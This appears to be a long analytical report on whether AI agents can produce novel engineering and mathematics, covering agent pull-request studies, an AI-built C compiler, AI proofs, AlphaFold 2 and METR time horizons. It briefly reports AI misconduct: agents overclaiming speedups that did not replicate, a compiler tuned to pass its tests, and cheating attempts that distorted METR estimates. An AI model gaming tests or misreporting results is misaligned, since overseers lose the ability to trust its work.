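| Asks for a common kind of task | +13.1 |
| Describes expected behaviour and unusual cases | +10.7 |
| Avoids vague wording | +8.4 |
| Describes outside services or libraries involved | −6.9 |
| Specifies configuration or versions | −9.4 |

The third row is the closest these data come to measuring the public record, and it supports the weak form of the claim. Its effect is about as large as those of completeness and size. Tasks that need the details in the last two rows depend on things outside the project, which an agent often can't see or test. This probably explains the results in those rows, rather than any harm from the details themselves.

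Requests that scored well on all the helpful criteria led to a merge 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those that scored badly on all of them. Clearer writing may not cause the whole difference, because teams on better-run projects may write better requests and also treat agents' work differently. A statistical model using only some facts about the project's history and the request's length predicted merges better than one using any single group of quality scores.

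Maintainers' stated reasons for rejection are weaker evidence of bad requests. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read the discussions of 306 rejected bug fixes and attributed only two rejections to a misunderstood requirement. They attributed 53 to inactivity, 21 to failed automated checks and 17 to incorrect or incomplete fixes. But 151 had no clear reason, and maintainers may close a pull request without comment when they see that the agent misunderstood the requirement.

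Performance work best illustrates how laborious checking can be. A reliable speed comparison takes repeated runs under controlled conditions, and few maintainers do this. In one of Qi and colleagues' cases, an agent reported cutting a calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change about an hour later, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. When the researchers ran 30 merged fixes themselves, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected fixes, six achieved the claimed improvement, although the researchers ran each only three times and mostly on test data that an agent had built.

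Checking code may now take companies more effort than writing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

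## Case reports: a C compiler, a new algorithm and new proofs

Field trials and pull requests consist almost entirely of work with known methods, so they can't show whether AI can find new ones. Detailed reports of single projects are better evidence on that question.

One case can prove that something is possible. For example, an AI-written compiler that works on real programs refutes the forecast that AI cannot write one. But one case can't show how often AI would succeed, because people publish their successes and seldom count their failures. If someone gives agents 50 projects and writes about the one that worked, the success rate is 2%, but readers see only the success. A single case also can't show what caused the success if several likely causes were present.

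### A C compiler for $20,000

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks without internet access. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It can compile the Linux kernel for three processor architectures, as well as SQLite, FFmpeg and Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

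The agents produced 140 million tokens of output, or 1,400 for every line of the finished program. A line of code is perhaps a dozen tokens, so nearly all of the output went into reasoning, notes and code that they later replaced.

Carlini gave a few agents fixed roles, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation. The others chose their own tasks. Each reserved one by writing a small file, did the work, merged the result with the other agents' code and picked another. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He gathered good test suites, wrote scripts that built real programs with the new compiler, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake.

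This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failures, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux was a single giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, a standard free C compiler. A script compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it broke, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 4,000 in about 12 builds. GCC therefore served as a specification in the form of a working example, like the original programs in MirrorCode.

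The compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also fails at one small step on ordinary PCs, which start up in an old 16-bit mode. Linux limits the code that runs in that mode to 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke working parts. The 16-bit failure counts against the documentation claim, since GCC can do the job and its source code is public. It also counts against the view that AI can do whatever is easy to check, since a computer can measure a file's size instantly.

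Lattner read the code and its history and judged it a competent textbook implementation, the kind that strong undergraduates might build early in a project. The design follows LLVM, the compiler framework Lattner started, even in the names of internal steps. In his view, Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He also found design choices that help the compiler pass its tests without solving the general problem, and concluded that it would not do well far beyond those tests. The compiler's public list of bugs appears to confirm this.

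Some critics dismissed the compiler as a copy. Lattner, who had himself learned from GCC while building Clang, called that ridiculous. Waldek Hebisch (2026), in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler*, explained why nobody can tell from the code alone whether it was copied. Anyone can rename variables and rearrange code mechanically, so a copy need not look like the original. There are also only a few sensible ways to organise a compiler, so two written independently will look alike.

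The compiler's lack of novelty is also weak evidence that the model can't produce novel designs, because nobody asked for one. Carlini wanted compatibility with GCC and specified a conventional internal form for the code. An unfamiliar architecture would have been risky, and the tests didn't measure novelty.

Compilers have textbooks, public source code, large test suites and a reference program to compare with, so we can't tell from this success which of them mattered. The earlier attempts are more informative, because Carlini had given the same project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The public material on compilers hardly changed between these attempts, but the models changed, and Carlini's tests and prompts may have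 changed too, since Hebisch suspects that Carlini built on what he had learned from earlier rounds.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

The compiler is on the lowest step of the novelty scale. The most novel work in this collection is *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on November 23, 2026.

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose a company wants to connect four villages, and the possible cables are A–B (cost 1), B–C (2), A–C (3), C–D (4) and B–D (5). In any loop, the most expensive link is unnecessary, so the company can drop A–C from the loop joining A, B and C, and B–D from the loop joining B, C and D. The three remaining cables form the minimum spanning tree, with a total cost of 7.

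With m possible links, an algorithm needs at least about m steps just to look at them all. A linear-time algorithm never needs more than a fixed multiple of m. The simplest textbook method starts by sorting the links by cost, which takes about m log m steps. Researchers had come very close to the ideal, as *Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm*, an entry in a list of open problems, described in August 2026:

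| Year | Researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Karger, Klein and Tarjan | Linear time on average, using random choices |
| 2000 | Chazelle | m × α steps without random choices |
| 2002 | Pettie and Ramachandran | An algorithm as fast as any can be, but of unknown speed |

The factor α grows without limit, but it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store, so removing it would make no difference to a cable company. Removing it mattered to theorists because they wanted to know whether the random choices were necessary.

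The 1995 algorithm takes a random half of the links, finds the cheapest network within that half, and then discards any link in the other half that is the most expensive in a loop it forms with that network. Because the half is chosen at random, few links are likely to remain. Removing the randomness is difficult because, according to lecture notes from the University of Alberta, an adversary can design a network that defeats any algorithm that always takes the same half. The obvious plan was to find a non-random rule for choosing links that no network could defeat, but researchers had been stuck on this for years.

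In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the authors on who did what. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then verified the proof, simplified it and made it clearer. Aaronson's wife had once spent about two years on the same problem.

The problem was thoroughly documented but its solution was missing, so the result belongs on step 3 of the scale. The 2002 algorithm complicates this a little. If the new algorithm works only by comparing costs, as the earlier record holders do, then the 2002 algorithm must also run in linear time, because no algorithm of that kind can beat it by more than a fixed factor. In that case, the public record had contained a linear-time algorithm for 24 years but lacked the idea needed to prove how fast such an algorithm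 can be.

The evidence for the result is a proof that the authors had to read, so the task was not checkable in the usual sense. Nobody could have confirmed the result by timing a program, because on any real network a factor below 5 is easily lost among other overhead. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore found a new method without a quick test for when to stop, though it could still look for errors in its own reasoning.

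People contributed more to other recent work on similar problems. The main ideas in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) came out of discussions between its authors and GPT-6 Astra. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) is about finding several separate spanning trees in one network. Its authors had proved that they could get almost k such trees and asked the model whether they could do better. It suggested that all k were possible and proposed an approach. They then wrote a proof with a substantially different structure, so it is hard to say whether the method is theirs or the model's.

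### Two conjectures that were false

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Erdős found grids in which the number of pairs per point keeps growing as n increases, though more slowly than any positive power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

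An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs exist for arbitrarily large n. Counting pairs in one arrangement can't establish a statement about infinitely many values of n, so this result also needed a proof. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified it.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that whenever a map made of polynomials stretches areas or volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y) preserves areas, so its factor is 1 everywhere. The polynomial map that subtracts the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes it.

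By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check such an example by calculating the stretching factor and then showing, for instance, that the map sends two different points to the same place and so cannot be undone. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A polynomial of degree 5 in three variables has 56 coefficients, and a map in three dimensions needs three polynomials. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^168 maps to try, or about 10^80, so something must have guided the search to the right region.

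Both results belong on step 3, because people had posed the problems long before but the record did not contain the answers. A proof is usually more useful as a method than a counterexample, because mathematicians can apply some of its steps to other problems, while a counterexample may be only a set of formulas that happens to work.

### New ideas or old ones combined

A sceptic can reply that all this is really step 2, and that the models only combined known tools. The best case for examining this objection is VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about algebra that theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, you choose one entry from every row and column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs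 only in its signs, and there are fast ways to calculate it for tables of any size. The conjecture was that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. On Aaronson's first reading, the two use similar techniques. Both begin with a highly non-trivial way of shortening a calculation and end with diagonalisation, a standard argument that he called "the oldest trick in the book". So they combine an old method with a step that specialists had not found in more than 40 years.

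Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians developed to attack a closely related question. If the models had just followed the best-documented approach, they would probably have used that theory. Luck is also a less likely explanation for two proofs than for one, unless both systems started from the same recent idea.

Most mathematicians also combine known ideas, so a standard of novelty that excludes these proofs would exclude most published mathematics too. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch joked about this in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), saying that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, unlike most mathematicians, who have new ideas and write them up well.

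### Records set with an old technique

The search for high-rank elliptic curves went differently. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point crosses it again at another solution in fractions, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Repeating constructions like this yields infinitely many such solutions. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of starting solutions needed to generate all the rest, and for this curve it is 1.

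Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

Given 32 solutions, a computer can quickly confirm that none of them follows from the others. Like autoresearch, the searches therefore had a clear goal and a fast check, and they made progress by applying something known. Fast checking was evidently not enough to produce a new method here, at least within three months. But people have little reason to look for a new technique while an old one still breaks records, so this case is weaker evidence of what the models could have invented.

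P versus NP has been harder to settle. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. The question has an exact statement and an enormous literature, and software could check a formal proof, but it was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson thought that an answer might come within days or might take more than a year.

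### The cases side by side

| Case | Public record | Novelty | How people could tell it worked | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Textbooks and several complete compilers | Step 1 | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Set the goal, wrote the tests, specified part of the design |
| Minimum spanning trees | Decades of papers, but no solution | Step 3 | Experts verified a proof | Minimal on the ideas; people verified and simplified |
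| Unit distances | A problem from 1946, but no solution | Step 3 | Nine mathematicians verified a proof | Posed the problem and verified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | A problem from 1939, but no counterexample | Step 3 | A short calculation | Posed the problem |
| Elliptic curves | A technique from 2006, but not the new curves | Step 1 or 2 | A standard calculation | Supplied the technique |

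All five problems had an exactly stated goal and a large literature. The public record of solutions doesn't decide what AI can do, since AI succeeded in the three middle rows without published solutions to draw on. Easy, automatic checks don't seem to decide it either, since the spanning tree result lacked them. The exact goals and large literature may have helped AI succeed, but they also made these problems famous enough to be reported on. If AI solved an equally hard problem in a field with ten published papers, few people would notice, and a failure would get no attention.

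There is no row for step 4. Like AlphaFold 2, the AI systems in these cases worked on questions that people had already asked.

### From theorems to software design

A spanning tree algorithm is software, so these cases apply directly to one part of engineering. When an engineer can state exactly what a calculation must produce and what would count as faster, AI can find methods that nobody has published. Much of a large program involves no such problem, because someone has to decide how to divide the program into parts, which details to hide from other programmers and what to leave out, and they cannot prove that a division is right.

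Mathematicians also have a version of this difficulty. Many recent proofs come with a formal version that a program called Lean can check line by line. Gasarch notes that a person can mistranslate a theorem for Lean, which then verifies a different statement from the one intended. In mathematics the intended statement is usually a sentence or two that specialists agree on, whereas the specification for a hospital's booking system would have to include everything that doctors, patients and accountants expect, and those expectations change after the program is finished.

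A proof also has to be right only once. Gasarch found that most of the recent AI papers were hard to read even for experts. That doesn't make the theorems less true, and Fortnow got a clearer version of one of the papers by asking Claude to rewrite it. But programmers have to keep changing a program for years, so code nobody can follow is a defect even when every test passes.

The C compiler is the only one of the five cases that bears on this, and its result was poor. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but further changes frequently broke something. This result comes from one model in February 2026, and stronger models might do better. The later mathematical results are not evidence that they do, because none of them required anyone to build on the result for years.

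### Which form of the claim survives

Under the strong form of the documentation claim, AI will almost always fail at tasks with little public record. If "record" means published solutions, the claim that AI never succeeds at such tasks is false. AI has also met Wyeth's standard for a novel insight, which is a proof of a genuine open conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson reported an AI proof of a conjecture that he and a colleague had posed in 2009 because of its implications for quantum computers. He had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

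A defender of the claim could weaken it to "almost never". Aaronson wrote that long-standing open problems were "dropping like flies", but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. If a model solved one open problem in a thousand and companies gave it 20,000, they would have 20 solutions to announce and 19,980 unreported failures. An employer could not rely on such a model, but 20 solved problems could be plenty for research. A low success rate is therefore not enough to support a forecast that AI will contribute no new methods.

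None of these cases compares two otherwise similar tasks that differ in documentation, so they can't refute the weak form of the claim, that AI does better on the better documented task. Documentation may even have helped in the successes. Each drew on a field with a long written record, and GPT-6.2 Astra might have made no progress on spanning trees if people had not spent decades publishing partial results.

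These cases also don't refute a narrower claim about design. Lattner argues that compilers advanced through conceptual leaps, such as new internal forms for code and new ways of structuring programs. In compiler design, the equivalent of the spanning tree result would be an internal form that AI invented and other teams adopted because it made their compilers easier to extend. Those teams could take years to find out whether the new form had made extending their compilers easier.

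## Protein folding as a test case

People who doubt that AI can do new engineering sometimes cite protein folding. It is a better test than compiler design because scientists can measure how good a new method is without waiting years. But the example is confusing because AlphaFold 2, the program behind the breakthrough, is itself an AI.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

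In 1961, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's sequence encodes its shape, so it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence. But trying every shape would take far too long. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) states that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10^52 years to fold if it tried shapes at random. Most simple proteins actually fold within seconds.

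### Who did the engineering

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the coordinates of its atoms. It can't write a program or plan an experiment. The 2021 paper had 34 human authors, who chose the data and designed the network. One of them, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, describes the work in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). The first AlphaFold was the best predictor in the world in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough to be useful to scientists, so a team led by John Jumper radically redesigned it.

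AlphaFold 2 therefore shows that a neural network can predict protein structures, but not that an AI can do the engineering that produced the network. It doesn't show that an AI can't do that engineering either, because the team finished its work in 2020, before there were useful coding agents to try it.

### What the team could build on

The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures found by experiment, supplied the training examples, and a contest called CASP provided a trusted way to score predictions. In the early 1990s, several groups had reported successes that may have come from "predicting" structures they already knew. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how John Moult and others started CASP in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years, teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has released.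 Assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

The main score is

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. A score of around 20 is close to random, and one above 95 is as accurate as an experiment.

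Biologists could also infer clues about a protein's shape from related proteins. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably close in the folded protein. From about 2010, researchers used better statistics to separate direct links between two positions from indirect links through other positions, and in 2017 they began using neural networks to estimate distances from the direct links. The first AlphaFold estimated distances this way, then used a separate procedure to build a shape that fit them.

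The Transformer, a network built mainly on attention, had been published in 2017, and researchers had already applied it to protein sequences. After the 2018 contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi publicly proposed training a single network all the way from sequence to structure.

### What AlphaFold 2 added

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins and lining up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. Earlier methods reduced this alignment to summary statistics, but AlphaFold 2 uses the alignment directly. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids.

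The alignment and the pair table then pass through 48 blocks of a new design, the Evoformer. In each block, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table affects which parts of the alignment receive attention. The network also revises the pair table by treating amino acids as corners of triangles and using two sides of each triangle to update the third. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 5 apart, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. These updates encourage estimates that could all belong to one real shape.

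Next, a structure module builds the shape. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them. The chain is allowed to break, so all the pieces can move at once. The module uses a new form of attention, invariant point attention, whose results stay the same however the whole protein is turned. The network then feeds its output back in as input and repeats the process several times.

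Jumper and colleagues trained all of these parts together. They also invented a measure of error that lines up the predicted and true structures on one amino acid at a time and checks how far the atoms are from their true positions. To get more training data, they had a trained network predict about 350,000 unknown structures, kept the predictions it was confident in, and trained a new network on those predictions and the real structures. They also removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed to the accuracy.

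| Contest | Best entry | Median score, all targets | Median score, hardest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | Other groups | – | About 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | First AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. One assessor said that the unnamed group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues tested this with a protein whose structure they had been unable to work out from their own measurements for almost ten years. They solved it readily using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, and the prediction could not have been copied because nobody had yet solved the structure.

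### A new method for a clear goal

As a new method for an old problem, AlphaFold 2 is on step 3 of the novelty scale, but much of it was a combination of known methods:

| Part | Already on the public record | New in AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of related proteins | Statistics on which positions change together | Attention applied to the alignment, in constant exchange with the pair table |
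| Consistent distances | Separate programs that resolved contradictions | Triangle updates inside the network |
| Reasoning about shapes in space | Networks that handle rotation, but too slowly for whole proteins | Invariant point attention |
| Training from sequence to structure | AlQuraishi's proposal and early, less accurate attempts | A version that reached the accuracy of experiments |
| Learning from a network's own predictions | A similar technique | Its use on protein structures |

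AlphaFold 2 still counts as new under AlphaIdeaBench's rule because it changed both the algorithm and its objective. But an agent that could only combine published ideas would have had many relevant ones to use.

The other teams at CASP14 had access to almost the same public record. Of the 146 entries, many from experts who had worked on the problem for years, only one came close to experimental accuracy. An agent that failed to invent AlphaFold 2 would have been in the same position as nearly everyone in the field, so the example is a poor way to distinguish AI from human engineers.

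Structure prediction is also checkable, because a program can immediately compare a prediction with a known structure. Kohli writes that it had "all the right ingredients" for AI, namely a huge number of possible answers, a measurable goal and plenty of data. Testing a new network design was much slower than testing a prediction, because someone had to train the network first. The full training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments one after another on tiny language models. The same number of full training runs would take about 21 years, so an agent would have to try most ideas on smaller networks.

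### Solving a problem and posing one

*Artificial intelligence for science*, by Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman, classes structure prediction as an "easy" problem because of its form. People had already specified the input, the output and a way to measure the error, so they only had to find a function that made the error small, though this can still take enormous effort. The hard problem is to decide what a theory should explain and what constraints it has to meet. For example, most chemists in 18th-century Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions. Antoine Lavoisier had to include and measure it before there were equations to balance.

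Battleday and Gershman's own account of AlphaFold 2 makes the distinction less clear. Anfinsen's problem included the process by which a chain folds. They credit AlphaFold 2's designers with setting aside that process and asking only for the final shape, which made it possible to use the huge databases of related sequences. If they are right, the team partly posed the problem it solved. However, CASP's organizers had been asking for final shapes since 1994, and other groups already used related sequences, so earlier researchers deserve most of the credit for this choice.

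The new measure of error is a better example of posing a problem within the project. Nobody had told the team what its network should minimise during training, and a good choice made the larger problem easier to solve. Most engineering projects involve many small decisions of this kind, so an agent that has been given a goal still has to pose some problems itself.

It is also doubtful that posing a problem is always harder than solving it. People had been asking for half a century how to predict a protein's shape, and Lupas and colleagues wonder whether the answer was beyond the human mind. RAND considers such computational successes weaker evidence of understanding than a new concept that people can grasp and build on. That may be true, but a forecast about engineering depends on what AI can produce, and people have posed many important problems that they haven't solved.

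Kohli finds that precise problem statements matter more as agents improve, because a powerful agent tends to find a solution that breaks an assumption the scientists forgot to write down. He also expects future systems to propose their own hypotheses. In 2024, Battleday and Gershman thought only people could do the hard part, though they called the AI Scientist arguably the first attempt at it by an AI system. Its ideas were mostly small additions to a model, based on what had worked in earlier papers.

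### Agents working on biological models

The closest existing test is *AgentFold* (2026), in which a group of agents tried to improve a structure predictor. People chose the starting model, the data and the scores. The agents proposed changes, wrote and debugged the code, trained each version, and recorded what worked. They tried about 80 versions, using around 5,000 hours of processor time and 170 million tokens.

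The score was lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. The researchers allowed each of the three search methods in the table 36 evaluations.

| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.232 |
| The same agents, with choices made at random | 0.260 |
| Separate proposals from OpenAI's Codex | 0.265 |
| AgentFold | 0.285 |

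Random choices achieved about half of AgentFold's gain, so much of the improvement came from making many reasonable changes and keeping the best. Some of it was also luck, because the gain fell from 0.053 to 0.036 when the researchers retrained the best version and the starting model several times. The gain remained when they used a deeper network. The best version placed nearby atoms more accurately but hardly improved the overall shape.

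The starting model was a cut-down form of ESMFold, a predictor that came after AlphaFold 2 and shares its structure module. The agents' best version adjusted invariant point attention and added controls on how far each piece could move. The agents were therefore refining a design that people had invented, and they had help from published papers. The set-up was also tiny, with a single block in the main part of the network and 1,000 proteins to train on, so it was a limited test of what a major redesign could do.

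Agents can also improve a model's results without changing the model. In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose which related sequences to give AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. The agent could run AlphaFold 3 up to 60 times per target, but it never saw the true structure, so it could judge predictions only indirectly, by AlphaFold 3's own confidence scores. For pairs of proteins from different species, the average score on one benchmark rose from 0.465 to 0.612 out of 1. Similarly, Anthropic had Claude use existing models to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, and supplied extensive documentation in a single prompt of about 16,000 words.

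*NatureBench* (2026) comes closer to requiring agents to devise a method. It gives them 90 problems from papers in Nature journals, with the data but without the papers' solutions or internet access. Each agent has four hours and at most one graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.7 at least matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. On the 16 tasks about proteins, it matched nine results and clearly beat two.

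The ten agents succeeded most often by turning the problem into a familiar kind of prediction, and failed most often because they chose the wrong method. Because these papers date from 2022 to 2025, some may also have been in the models' training data.

To check the tasks, the researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to follow their methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or did better, on 30 of the 90 tasks. When it didn't have the papers and could use any method, it fully matched the published result on 33. Having a description of a successful method evidently didn't make the work easy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because following someone else's method can be harder than choosing a convenient one.

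Google's system ERA did better on a problem with a public leaderboard. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), ERA wrote programs that combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories. People supplied the task and the scoring metric. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard. Combining pairs of existing methods succeeded in 29 of 55 cases, while only one of 12 ideas from Google's hypothesis-generating AI succeeded. These results fit the pattern in AgentFold, where the agents did well by modifying and combining what was already there.

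None of these experiments tested whether an agent could invent a method like AlphaFold 2's from what people knew before it existed, and no published test appears to have done so.

### What a fair challenge would ask

Asking an agent to build AlphaFold 2 today would test step 1. Jumper and colleagues published detailed pseudocode and released their program, and other researchers have built open versions that anyone can train. A course page, *Code Walkthrough*, teaches a miniature version in about 650 lines of code. It learns nine proteins in 20 minutes and is useless for biology, but it includes the main parts of such a model.

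Rebuilding a known breakthrough can still be a good test of engineering. In *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch*, agents had to work from a short description to recreate AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns games by playing against itself, for Connect Four. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three hours on an ordinary computer. Its program won seven of eight games as first player against a program that plays perfectly, while no other agent's program won more than two. A similar test with AlphaFold 2 would show whether an agent can implement a large, well-documented design, but not whether it could have invented the design.

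To test invention, researchers would have to give an agent roughly what the AlphaFold team had in 2018: the goal, the known structures and sequences, the papers published by then, and enough computing power to train full-sized networks. They would have to withhold AlphaFold 2, its predictions and every later model based on it. Today's language models were trained on text that describes the solution, so the test would need a model trained only on text from 2018 or earlier.

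The alternative is to test the agent on a similar problem that is still unsolved when the test begins. One candidate is predicting the structure of RNA, a related molecule with far fewer known structures. Bouatta and colleagues questioned whether AlphaFold 2's approach would work for it. Battleday and Gershman point to another candidate, proteins with few known relatives. People could tell the agent the goal and how it will be scored, but give no hints about the method. The final scoring should use unreleased structures, as CASP does, because an agent that makes hundreds of attempts against one benchmark will partly overfit to it. AgentFold used the same benchmark to choose its best version and to report its main results.

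The choice of pass mark matters as much as the choice of problem. An agent that matched the second-best team at CASP14 would have shown expert ability, even though its error would have been almost three times AlphaFold 2's. If the pass mark were AlphaFold 2's accuracy, every other team in the contest would have failed.

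## Forecasts, bets and a test that could settle the dispute

Many forecasts of AI progress in software start from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Most of these forecasts are now out of date, usually because progress was faster than the forecasters expected. Task length does not distinguish familiar work from new work, so these forecasts can be right about the pace of progress without settling the dispute about novelty.

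### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

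P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the agent completes half of the tasks of length h and 80% of those a quarter as long. Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits this curve, with a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The professionals have little background for each task, like new employees, so an engineer who knew the project would need less time.

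| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The first five figures are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is from METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used added tasks that were much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the 2025 paper. At the newer rate, 12 hours in February would become about 46 hours by September, so GPT-6 Astra is close to the trend.

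### How uncertain the figures are

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was wide because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few failures to show where its limit was. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in the set at that time took people 16 hours or more. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

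Cheating can affect horizon estimates even more than a shortage of long tasks. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours counting cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours excluding them, and over 270 hours counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

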